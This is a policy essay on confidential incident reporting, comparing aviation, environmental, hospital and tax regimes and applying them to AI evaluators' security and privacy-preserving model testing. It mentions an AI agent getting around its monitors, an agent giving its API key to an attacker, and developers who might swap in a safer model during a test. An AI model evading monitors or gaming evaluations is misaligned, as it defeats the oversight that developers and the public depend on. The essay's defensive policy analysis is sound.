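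But the reports went to an FAA office in Washington, and the FAA could fine pilots or suspend their licenses. Reporters had to ask for anonymity, which the agency promised only as far as the law allowed. Most aviation organizations opposed the program. In *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun (1980) traces some of their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose participants believed the agency had manipulated or left out data they supplied.

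The FAA then asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA had no power to punish pilots and wanted the data for its research on human error. It began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on April 15, 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) kept the waiver for everyone involved in an incident, but NASA would now remove names without waiting for a request, normally within 48 hours. The FAA also agreed not to discipline anyone based on a report of reckless conduct, although it could still act on independent evidence.

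### What happens to a report

A pilot who files a report today gives a name and contact details on an identification strip, then describes what happened. NASA first checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, and copies both to the FAA, all with the names still attached.

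According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. NASA asks for the reporter's name only so that the analysts can telephone for more detail. It then stamps the identification strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. It deletes identifying details from the text, enters selected reports in a public database and destroys the originals. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts an organization that can fix it, without naming anyone.

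Eisenbraun recounts an early case in which controllers near Las Vegas had assigned a pilot an altitude of 3,500 feet where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. It was the second such report. NASA told the FAA, which changed the local procedures without needing the pilot's name.

Pilots now have two kinds of immunity. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes a regulation that bars the agency from using ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement, except for information about crimes and accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can investigate and record a finding against the pilot. It will still waive the fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

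- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot proves that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip provides that proof, so NASA does not need to keep the pilot's name in its files. The pilot decides whether to show the strip to the FAA.

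William Reynard, who directed the program at NASA, considered use immunity essential but thought a reporting system might succeed without a waiver of penalties. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, he noted that the aviation community had not specifically requested the waiver. He also stressed that people stop volunteering information if they see no results. NASA returned each strip with a letter of thanks, new forms and its safety newsletter.

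### What the growth in reports can show

Reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, according to congressional testimony cited by Eisenbraun. The system's designers had expected 2,000 reports a year, but it received more than 5,000.

| Period | Reports to NASA |
|---|---|
| April to July 1976 | 1,464 |
| April 1976 to 1979 | More than 17,000 in total |
| 1997 | About 32,000 a year |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
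| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |

The figure for the first three months comes from Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, and the 1997 figure comes from *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports.

The waiver alone probably does not explain the early success, although many people in aviation credited it. The FAA had offered almost the same waiver in 1975, when few people reported. The larger changes came in 1976, when a neutral agency began receiving the reports and removing names automatically. Aviation organizations also began recommending the program to their members, after the FAA agreed to keep the names of airlines and aircraft models out of the database. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes, but it suggests that a waiver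 achieves little if people distrust the agency offering it.

An earlier program suggests that immunity matters too. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA collected reports of near collisions under a promise of immunity. It withdrew the promise after about a year, and reports fell so far that the agency abandoned the program. This account comes from people defending immunity before Congress in 1979, and Eisenbraun does not give monthly figures to show how quickly reporting fell.

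In July 1979, the FAA narrowed the NASA program's waiver to protect only the person who filed the report, and only if that person had no previous violation since the program began. By Reynard's count, NASA had received more than 297,000 reports after about 19 years, or roughly 17,000 a year after the change. Reporting therefore did not depend on immunity for everyone involved. We can't tell from this experience whether reporting would have survived without any waiver, because the FAA never tried that.

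These counts are also an imperfect measure of candor. Reports fell by 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, which NASA (2021) attributed to fewer flights during the pandemic. Airlines can now forward reports from their internal systems, which raises the total without necessarily revealing anything new. The FAA warns that some people report to reduce their own culpability and that others do not report at all.

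The content of the reports is more persuasive. More than 70 percent described human error, and Reynard found that most reporters frankly admitted their own mistakes. Billings and colleagues found that about 99 percent of early reporters gave enough detail for NASA to contact them. They may have done so out of trust, but they also had to supply an address to get the strip back as proof.

### Flight data from the airlines

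An ASRS report usually comes from an individual, who may fear losing a license. AI developers are more like airlines, which share flight data through programs called Flight Operational Quality Assurance. Aircraft record this data automatically, and it can show, for example, that crews often approach a particular runway too fast.

Airlines and pilots' associations told the FAA that they would leave voluntary flight-data programs unless it wrote a limit on enforcement into its regulations. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) added that limit, which bars the agency from using the data to punish a participating airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, an airline must follow an FAA-approved plan, submit summary statistics and report the corrective actions it takes.

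A separate regulation, Part 193, governs who may see the information. Before protecting voluntary submissions, the FAA must find that they concern safety or security and help it do its job, that disclosure would discourage people from providing them, and that withholding them is consistent with its responsibilities. Under the eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*, the FAA does not release protected information in response to a public-records request. If it receives a subpoena, it consults the company and withholds the information unless the FAA and the company agree to release it or a court orders its release. Other agencies must promise in writing to protect anything they receive.

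The FAA did not apply Part 193 to flight data until April 2003, more than a year after the limit on enforcement took effect. Until then, participating airlines had not let even summary statistics leave their premises, according to the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), which updates the 2003 order. This suggests that the airlines wanted protection from publicity as well as punishment, although the FAA had reason to emphasize their reluctance because it had to justify the secrecy. The agency also acknowledged that airlines remained highly reluctant to share data even with the new protection, because an official might release it improperly.

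Neither regulation fully protects airlines in lawsuits. After an American Airlines flight crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a judge ordered the airline to give its internal safety data to the plaintiffs. AviationPros' *More Protection?* notes that Part 193 would not have covered the data because the airline had not submitted it to the FAA. It adds that a court could also order the FAA to release protected data. A company that mainly fears plaintiffs therefore needs a privilege that covers its own copy of the data.

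### Environmental audits

US states chose different ways to protect companies' internal environmental audits, which makes the protections easier to compare. Oregon passed the first such law in 1993, and more than 20 states eventually adopted a privilege for audit documents, immunity from penalties for violations that companies found and reported, or both.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed a broad privilege and offered lower penalties instead. Under its Audit Policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it discovers a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. The agency may still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm.

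*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied which facilities disclosed violations under this policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity for the violations they disclosed. The paper's main findings concern immunity and enforcement, not privilege, which makes sense because a privilege keeps an audit document out of court but does little for a company that is about to tell the regulator what the document contains.

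Inspections and leniency seem to work together to encourage disclosure. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) found that hazardous-waste facilities disclosed more often when they were inspected frequently, and that those that disclosed were less likely to be inspected later. The reduction was larger for facilities with poor records. Some companies may therefore confess to a small violation to keep inspectors away from larger ones.

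Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) give some support to this suspicion in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, which compares violations disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often involved paperwork than emissions. But Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that companies that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter inspections may have been justified.

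These studies all compare companies that chose to disclose with companies that did not. A company with conscientious managers might both disclose more and pollute less, whatever the law offered. States that granted immunity may also have differed from other states in ways that affected disclosure. The studies show that immunity and inspections are associated with more disclosure, but they are weaker evidence of how much of the increase either one caused.

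### Hospital safety reports

Hospitals have particular reason to fear malpractice suits, so Congress gave them a legal privilege in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error or near miss to a patient safety organization, an outside body that looks for patterns across many hospitals, and plaintiffs generally cannot obtain that analysis or use it in court. The privilege does not cover medical records or other documents that exist separately, so an injured patient can still use those to prove what happened.

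*Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), a survey of hospitals by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, found that 59 percent of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 97 percent considered the arrangement valuable, and 80 percent said that feedback had helped prevent further incidents. Many of the hospitals that did not take part thought the program duplicated their other safety work, so legal protection is only one of the things hospitals consider. The survey relied on hospitals' own opinions and did not compare reporting with and without the privilege.

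Some courts have narrowed the protection. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that the privilege did not cover incident reports that state law required hospitals to create. The Florida Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), where the patient also relied on a state constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents.

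These rulings did not make hospitals abandon the program, since most were taking part when the inspector general reported in 2019. But the rulings may have changed what hospitals wrote, which participation figures would not show. A cautious hospital could submit a bare account of an error and discuss the causes only in conversation, leaving no document of that discussion for a plaintiff to request.

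### When firms change what they record

Since 2010, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has required large companies to list their uncertain tax positions, meaning claims on their tax returns that the agency might reject. A company generally has to list a position if it has set money aside in its audited accounts in case it loses a dispute over it. The IRS can use this list to decide what to audit.

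Towery (2017), in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting for Income Taxes*, examined confidential tax returns alongside companies' public accounts. After the disclosure requirement began, companies recorded smaller reserves for uncertain tax positions but did not claim fewer tax benefits. Some apparently changed their accounts to avoid listing a position while still claiming the benefit.

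The companies presumably knew about their doubtful claims, unlike a developer who skips a test to avoid finding out about a risk. But they recorded the claims differently, which also made their accounts less useful to investors. Tax secrecy could not prevent this because the companies were worried about the IRS itself.

This is evidence against relying on a duty to report without limiting how the reported information can be used, though tax is an extreme case. The IRS collects more money when it wins a dispute, whereas a safety regulator can often achieve its purpose by getting the company to fix a fault.

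### Reports of AI incidents and near misses

The Virginia crash has a close parallel in AI. If one developer's agent finds a way around its monitors without causing any damage, another developer's agent may find the same weakness later. The first developer has little reason to publicize the incident. A shared reporting system could let other developers learn about the weakness without revealing which company discovered it.

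A neutral recipient would make these limits easier to maintain. Evaluators such as METR cannot fine a developer, and neither can the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it belongs to a department with regulatory powers. But neutrality would not be enough, because a regulator with authority over the developer could still demand the reports. NASA could protect pilots because the FAA promised in writing not to seek their identities, and an evaluator would need a similar promise from every such regulator.

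Removing names would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. A report of flying too low near Las Vegas could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies build the most capable models. A description of the model, its tools or the system it broke into could easily identify the company. Deleting those details might make the report useless to engineers elsewhere. Removing names would be more useful for protecting the employees involved, who may fear their managers as much as any regulator.

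A use limit would therefore have to provide more of the protection. The aviation rule covers information "derived" from a report as well as the report itself, and an AI rule would need the same language. Otherwise a regulator could read about an incident in a report, request the logs from the developer and claim to have found independent evidence. If a regulator has to receive the reports itself, it could assign them to staff who take no part in enforcement, and it could record where its investigators got each lead.

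As with attorney-client privilege, the protection should cover the report but not the underlying logs. Developers would still have some reason to hesitate before disclosing, but a rule that let a company make its logs unavailable by attaching them to a safety report would be much worse.

The tax study also suggests that the triggers for a duty to report should be chosen carefully. If a developer had to report every incident its staff classified as "severe", staff might start classifying such incidents as "moderate". A better rule would require reports of events that an auditor could check in the logs, such as an agent using a password nobody had given it or contacting a system outside its assigned task.

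Lawmakers should also decide how voluntary and mandatory reporting interact. In the Kentucky case, the voluntary program's privilege did not cover incident reports because the state required their creation. An AI developer could face the same difficulty if one law required it to report an incident and another protected only voluntary submissions. Applying the use limit to both kinds of report would avoid this, and the developer would not have to work out which law applied before disclosing a fault.

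### Whether immunity excuses recklessness

Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA in the late 1970s, objected that the original waiver let violators escape punishment even when other people had seen the violation. He reported that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. In 1976 and 1977, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and the waiver prevented another 116. In March 1979, Bond proposed abolishing the waiver while keeping reports anonymous.

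The program's defenders accepted that some people abused it but considered the damage small. Of about 3,300 FAA inquiries to NASA that the program's managers examined from 1978, only 175 matched a report. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, calculated that about 28 percent of the enforcement actions were blocked because the FAA missed the 45-day deadline for asking NASA. He attributed another 40 percent to faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. These figures weaken Bond's claim about the amount of harm, but not his complaint that a pilot could escape punishment for a violation committed in plain view.

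The complaint is more serious for AI than for aviation. Pilots have a strong reason to be careful whatever the FAA does, because they are on the plane. A developer's managers might gain a lot from releasing a risky model early, while other people would suffer most of the harm if it failed. If confessing promptly always removed the penalty, the company could take the risk and report any trouble afterwards.

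The usual reply is to exclude the worst conduct from immunity, and the 1979 compromise kept such exclusions and added more. But exclusions are harder to apply to a company than to a pilot. One engineer may have warned about a fault, another may have misunderstood the warning, and a manager may have approved the release without seeing it. An AI rule could deny immunity if a senior manager knew of a specific danger and went ahead without addressing it. It should also exclude false or deliberately incomplete reports, so that a developer could not gain protection by admitting only part of what happened.

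Deadlines stop a company from waiting to see whether anyone else discovers the incident. The FAA's 10-day deadline runs from when the pilot should have known about the violation, so a pilot gains no advantage by not looking. A complex AI incident may take much longer to understand, so a developer could file a short notice within days and a full account later. The 1976 aviation rules allowed this, with five days for the notice and 15 for the full report.

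A duty to fix the fault matters most when the same incident could happen again. The flight-data rule lets the airline decide on corrective action, but the FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline does not deal with a danger the data reveals. The airline then loses protection for data it collects afterward, but its earlier data stays protected. An AI regulator could use the same penalty, which would give developers a reason to fix faults without making them regret earlier disclosures.

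## Leaks and the security measures that reduce them

A use limit restrains a regulator that obeys the law, but it does not stop a thief or an employee who leaks a file, so firms also care how well a recipient guards their information. Several breaches show how firms react when the recipient fails.

### The breach at a bank regulator

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises more than 1,000 of the largest American banks. On February 11, 2025, Microsoft warned the agency about unusual activity between OCC staff mailboxes and a service account, which is meant for software instead of a person. The account had administrator privileges, so whoever controlled it could read many people's mail. In a letter to bank chief executives that April, the OCC (2025) acknowledged that an intruder had accessed supervisory information the banks had provided.

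Bloomberg reported that the hackers had spied on more than 100 accounts for over a year. Finextra reported that the hackers had obtained more than 150,000 emails. It noted that banks routinely wrote to the agency about their finances, their defenses against hackers and weaknesses they had found in their own systems, so a thief could use the emails to attack or extort the banks.

The day after the OCC's letter, Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had paused electronic sharing with the agency. Sagalow (2025), writing for S&P Global, cited other media reports that Bank of America had done the same.

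This is the clearest example of a leak changing how firms disclose information, but the reports describe only a pause in electronic sharing, not a refusal to answer examiners, who can legally demand what they need. Banks could still deliver paper or flash drives, though advisers told Sagalow that these were less efficient. The inconvenience may have reduced informal communication, since a bank is less likely to send an early warning by courier than by email, but nobody has published evidence either way.

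The OCC made matters worse by taking a long time to explain the breach. It issued a public notice on February 26 but did not classify the breach as a major incident or inform Congress until April. Sagalow cites a Wall Street Journal report that many banks learned of the breach from the news. By mid-April the agency knew which messages the intruder had opened but was still working out what they contained. It promised to tell each bank whether the intruder had seen information about that bank, and hired outside firms to check the two systems that banks use to upload files.

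An AI evaluator could prepare for a breach by keeping a register of what each developer has sent and where it is stored. It could then tell a developer within a day or two what a thief might have read. A cybersecurity lawyer told Sagalow that the OCC should have moved sensitive files out of email, and an AI evaluator should do the same.

### Leaks with other causes

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the work of American audit firms. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former staff of the board leaked confidential lists to KPMG of the audits the board planned to inspect. People at KPMG used the lists to improve their paperwork before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams.

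The stolen information belonged to the regulator, and the firm under inspection benefited from it. An AI developer could benefit in the same way by obtaining an evaluator's test questions. The leak gave audit firms no new reason to withhold information, and they could not legally have refused inspection anyway.

In 2016 hackers breached EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the SEC, and took earnings announcements that companies had submitted but not yet published. The SEC alleged in 2019 that traders had used them to make at least $4.1 million. Companies had to keep filing after the breach, but the SEC itself cut back what investment funds had to disclose. It postponed a new requirement for funds to submit monthly reports on their holdings, then let them submit the reports once a quarter, partly to reduce the amount of sensitive data in its systems. The funds kept the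 monthly records themselves in case the SEC asked for them.

Outside attackers breached the European Medicines Agency in late 2020, while it was reviewing Covid-19 vaccines. They obtained documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, some of which appeared online in January 2021. The agency said that some of the leaked material had been altered in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. A developer in this position might have to publish more of the genuine document to show that the leaked version was false.

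Vaccine makers kept applying to the agency. AstraZeneca applied in January 2021 and Johnson & Johnson's vaccine division in February, but neither could have sold a vaccine across the European Union without applying. These breaches are therefore weak evidence about voluntary disclosure. A better comparison would be a company that loses the secrets of firms that are free to stop dealing with it.

### A supplier that lost a customer

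Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed a major breach. Its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it held material from several direct competitors, as many evaluators do.

The attack on Mercor began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), hackers stole a maintainer's credentials and in March 2026 used them to publish two versions of the library that collected passwords and access keys from any computer that installed them. These versions were available for only about 40 minutes. Court filings and the hackers' claims suggest that Mercor lost about four terabytes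 of data, which may have included details of how its customers select and label training data.

Meta paused its work with its supplier Mercor after a breach. A company spokesman confirmed the pause to The Wall Street Journal, in an article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta later said it had ended the relationship as part of a security review, teiss reported.

The other large customers appear to have stayed. OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects, and in July Dina (2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of a year earlier, as Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

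Mercor said the breach had a limited effect on customer data because many customers worked on their own platforms. If so, that may help explain why most customers stayed. They also needed the training data Mercor sold. A developer gets less commercial benefit from an outside safety evaluation, so it might leave an evaluator more readily after a breach.

### How an evaluator guards what it holds

METR described its precautions in February 2026. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". Document and chat channel names begin with the level so that staff do not have to remember it. Staff cannot share a document outside the organization unless someone has marked it for sharing.

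METR applies the strictest level to unreleased models. Each model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can run the model or read its outputs, and they work in a private copy of METR's code. Colleagues on other projects therefore have little to leak by accident, and an intruder who takes over one account should not be able to see everything.

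Many of the slips METR warns its staff about are mundane. A calendar entry can appear on the display outside a meeting room. A staff member who says that METR does *not* have access to one company's model helps the listener guess whose model it does have. A bet on a public prediction market could also reveal confidential information. New employees practice answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR logs and reviews slips and near misses.

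METR also requires strong authentication and approved devices, monitors its systems for suspicious activity, and has outside experts test its security at least once a year. These measures contributed to its SOC 2 Type I certification, an auditor's opinion that an organization's controls were suitably designed as of a particular date. A Type II report would also cover whether the controls worked over a period of months.

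Each developer can inspect an evaluator's security, but this takes time and lets a reluctant developer use security as an excuse to reject the evaluator. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends that national authorities certify or accredit outside evaluators. A common standard would make it harder for developers to reject evaluators that met it, although a demanding standard could exclude small organizations and academics.

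### Two incidents at METR

In August 2026, METR published an account of the theft and the probing attack it had experienced that spring, both of which started with ordinary mistakes (METR, 2026).

In March, a researcher who had no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal rented server. The researcher had used AI to write the server's web application, and a bug in it silently disabled the login page. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that lets a program use a company's models, and the agent gave it. METR suspects the attacker found the site by searching lists of newly registered web addresses.

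Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits on publicly available models. METR did not notice at first because its own evaluations use models heavily and often produce strange errors. The developer had donated the credits, so METR also received no bill that might have raised suspicion. METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, perhaps to access unreleased models. They used AI agents to look for vulnerabilities, tried passwords stolen elsewhere and attempted to trick staff into revealing their credentials. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. When it restored its public transcript viewer a few days later, it overlooked a bug that could have let outsiders read unpublished results.

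The database behind the viewer was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but it included some sensitive data. An independent researcher found the bug and reported it to METR, which took that part of the service offline and paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same entry point earlier, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data.

METR's separation of sensitive data worked in the first incident, because the stolen key gave access only to public models. It partly failed in the second, when someone put sensitive data outside the protected area. METR has since moved its public applications to a separate system, so that a mistake in one should not expose internal data. It has also hired a security lead, introduced reviews for researchers' public applications and added spending alerts where it can.

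There is little evidence of how developers reacted. METR alerted the company whose credits the attacker had used, but has not named it publicly. In June, after both events, OpenAI gave METR GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning records and accounts of internal incidents, so at least one developer kept sharing sensitive information, but OpenAI may not have known about those events then.

### Ways to test without handing over the material

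Several methods keep the developer's material under the developer's control or inside protected hardware, so the evaluator never receives files that it could leak. Some also hide the evaluator's questions.

| Method | What the evaluator cannot see or take | What the developer cannot see | What the method relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure room | Copies of the material, though the evaluator can read it | Discussions held elsewhere | Physical searches and the visitor's discretion |
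| Tests on the developer's machines | Anything the developer does not open | Very little, since the developer can record every query | The developer's honesty about what it provides and records |
| Hashed answers | The model's weights | The correct answers, unless it guesses them | Answers that are hard to guess |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The model's weights | Nothing, if the developer runs the test itself | Mathematics and correct software |
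| Double-blind test | The weights and any redacted model code | The test questions, the model's responses and any redacted test code | The chip maker and the cloud provider |

### Secure rooms and the developer's machines

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed testing AI models in secure facilities like those that intelligence agencies use. As in the copyright cases, visitors give up their phones. The room also blocks sound and electromagnetic signals, and staff regularly search it for hidden devices. Inside, evaluators could have full access to a model, including its weights.

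The proposal was a response to two leaks. A model from the French developer Mistral appeared online in January 2024, reportedly leaked by an employee of a company that had received it. Meta had planned to release LLaMA gradually to researchers and partners, but the model appeared on the forum 4chan a week after its announcement. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that neither leak involved an audit, but giving an evaluator a copy of the weights creates the same risk.

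They also suggested a cheaper alternative, a locked-down laptop that connects to the developer's systems but has no working ports for drives, printers or extra screens. The developer could watch for unusual activity and lock the laptop remotely. The laptop resembles the isolated computers that litigants use to inspect source code, but it isn't kept in a guarded room, so a user could still photograph the screen.

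These restrictions protect large secrets much better than small ones. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, so stealing it by photographing screens of 3,000 characters would require tens of millions of photographs. But a useful training method might fit in a sentence, which a visitor could remember. No search at the door can prevent that, so the developer may still want a work bar.

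Secure rooms are expensive to build and inconvenient to use. Volkov and colleagues thought the rooms could be cost-effective in universities and cities with many AI companies, but did not calculate the cost. They left open whether working in one would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20 percent or by a factor of ten. In a one-week evaluation, even a 20 percent loss would equal one working day.

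Evaluators can also work at the developer's offices, as the METR and Redwood researchers did after the Hugging Face breach. MINT Lab reports that the researchers used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board the AI agents had used to communicate. Working on site lets evaluators read sensitive records and question the people who understand them, but the developer can see what they search for and could learn which explanation they suspect before they finish investigating it.

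Some information is sensitive mainly in bulk. A few pages of a model's reasoning may be of little use to a rival, but a huge collection could help it train a competing model. According to MINT Lab, the evaluator Apollo Research wants to examine large quantities of this reasoning from versions of a model saved during training. It suggests doing this on machines the developer controls, with a limit on how fast data can leave them. The limit could still let evaluators take away a few important passages as evidence.

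### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can let a developer prove something about a file without showing the file to anyone. The simplest tool is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash.

A developer could send an evaluator a hash of its incident log every week. If the evaluator later received the log, it could recalculate the hashes to check that nobody had edited the earlier entries. This would take almost no effort and reveal nothing in the meantime, but it would not detect incidents that nobody had recorded.

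*Hashmarks* (2023) applies the same idea to tests on dangerous subjects, where the evaluator does not want to publish the correct answers. Experts write the questions, and the evaluator publishes each one with a hash of its answer. A developer asks its model the questions, hashes the responses and counts the matches. The method works best for short answers with one correct wording. It fails if an answer is too easy to guess, because anyone can hash thousands of guesses until one matches. Because the questions are public, a developer could also train its model on them.

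A zero-knowledge proof lets an evaluator check a test result without seeing the model's weights or trusting the developer's computers. The developer first publishes a hash of the weights, which commits the developer to that exact model. It then runs the test and produces a mathematical proof that those weights, given the test input, produced the reported output. This would prevent the developer from substituting a safer model during the test.

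The main obstacle is that producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the model. Volkov and colleagues described scaling complex cryptography to the most advanced AI as an open research question. The proof also covers only the model the developer committed to, not any others the developer uses internally.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is cheaper because it relies on special chips instead of elaborate mathematical proofs. The chips create an enclave, a protected area in which a program can run without the computer's owner seeing its data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how this works:

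1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to create a signing key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognize the chip's signature.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates its hash. The chip signs a report containing these hashes, known as an attestation.
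4. A user checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software the user already trusts. The user also supplies a random number for the report to include, which shows that nobody is replaying an old one. Only then does the user send any data.

The hashes are useful only if the user knows what software they represent. Ideally, the developers publish the source code in a form that anyone can rebuild to get the same hash. An independent expert can then examine the code, rebuild it and tell everyone which hash to expect.

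Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the system still requires trust. The lowest layers of software belong to the chip maker, and outsiders cannot rebuild them. The privacy guarantee also assumes that the chip maker and the cloud provider will not collude against the user, and that nobody extracts the chip's secrets. In October 2025, researchers from institutions including Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys by attaching equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is impractical for most outsiders but not for a dishonest data center operator.

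An attestation also proves only which software ran, not that the test was good or that customers use the same model. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which model version is running as technically tractable with current methods. A customer or auditor could use such proof to check whether a developer had changed a model since its evaluation.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind test

In an ordinary test, the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them. If the questions end up in the training data, even by accident, the model's later scores are much less informative. Trask and colleagues cite other researchers who examined 31 models and found evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half. An evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, but developers rarely hand over their most valuable weights.

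A double-blind test uses an enclave to keep both sides' secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing AI developers, tested the model on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

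One side starts the enclave, and both sides check its attestation. Each side then uploads its secret material over an encrypted connection. The developer supplies the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator supplies the questions and the test code. The enclave runs the test only after both sides have approved the code, and it sends the results to whichever side they agreed on beforehand. The side that started the enclave can turn it off but has no other special powers.

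Approving the code is difficult because some of it is secret too. An evaluator would be foolish to approve hidden code that might send the evaluator's questions to the developer. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only operations on an approved list. These operations can, for example, add or multiply numbers, but they cannot send data out of the enclave. A program checks the hidden code against the list, so the other side can approve it without reading it.

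OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software coordinated the tests, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or responses. AVERI, which accepted no payment, decrypted and graded the responses from its own test. MINT Lab reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and that nobody published a safety score.

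The pilot was a large advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the British government's AI institute, which used GPT-2, an old public model, and five public questions. But it did not fully implement the design. Google's engineers could not practically rebuild Gemini using only open-source components, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system.

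Google's several roles created a more basic weakness. An enclave is supposed to protect users from the cloud provider, but Google owned both the cloud and the model, and its services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than an enclave user is supposed to trust a cloud provider. There is no sign that Google abused that trust, and its access to the questions was still much more restricted than in an ordinary test. A future test could use another company's cloud and an independent verification service, although Google would then have to trust a competitor's data center with its weights.

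Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5 percent, based on measurements by the chip maker Nvidia. They found that legal agreements and code review took much more effort. The pilot needed only one graphics processor. The largest models run on many at once, and the researchers still have to extend the method to encrypted clusters of processors.

Double-blind tests suit government evaluations that use classified questions about weapons or hacking, because a government could test a developer's model without revealing what it knows. They are much less useful for incident reports, training records and staff interviews. Software can score a model's answers inside an enclave, but an evaluator judging whether a company handled an incident responsibly has to read the report, and will remember what it said.

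## Agreements for testing models before release

Once evaluators have read a developer's secrets, the developer relies mainly on a contract to control what they write, whom they tell and where they work next. The contract also affects how much the public learns about a model's risks. Under OpenAI's agreements, the terms themselves are confidential, but the company published excerpts from several agreements in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

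### The main clauses

An agreement has to settle what the evaluator will receive, and when. By default, OpenAI gives testers models it intends to release, and it adds more sensitive access when a critical safety question requires it. For GPT-5 in 2025, it shared early versions of the model and selected results from its own tests. Some testers also received the model's raw reasoning or a version with fewer safeguards. Where necessary, OpenAI agreed not to retain testers' data, which helps keep their questions secret. According to Sato, METR gave OpenAI an interim report on August 1, only six days before the model's release. METR published its evaluation on release day, August 7.

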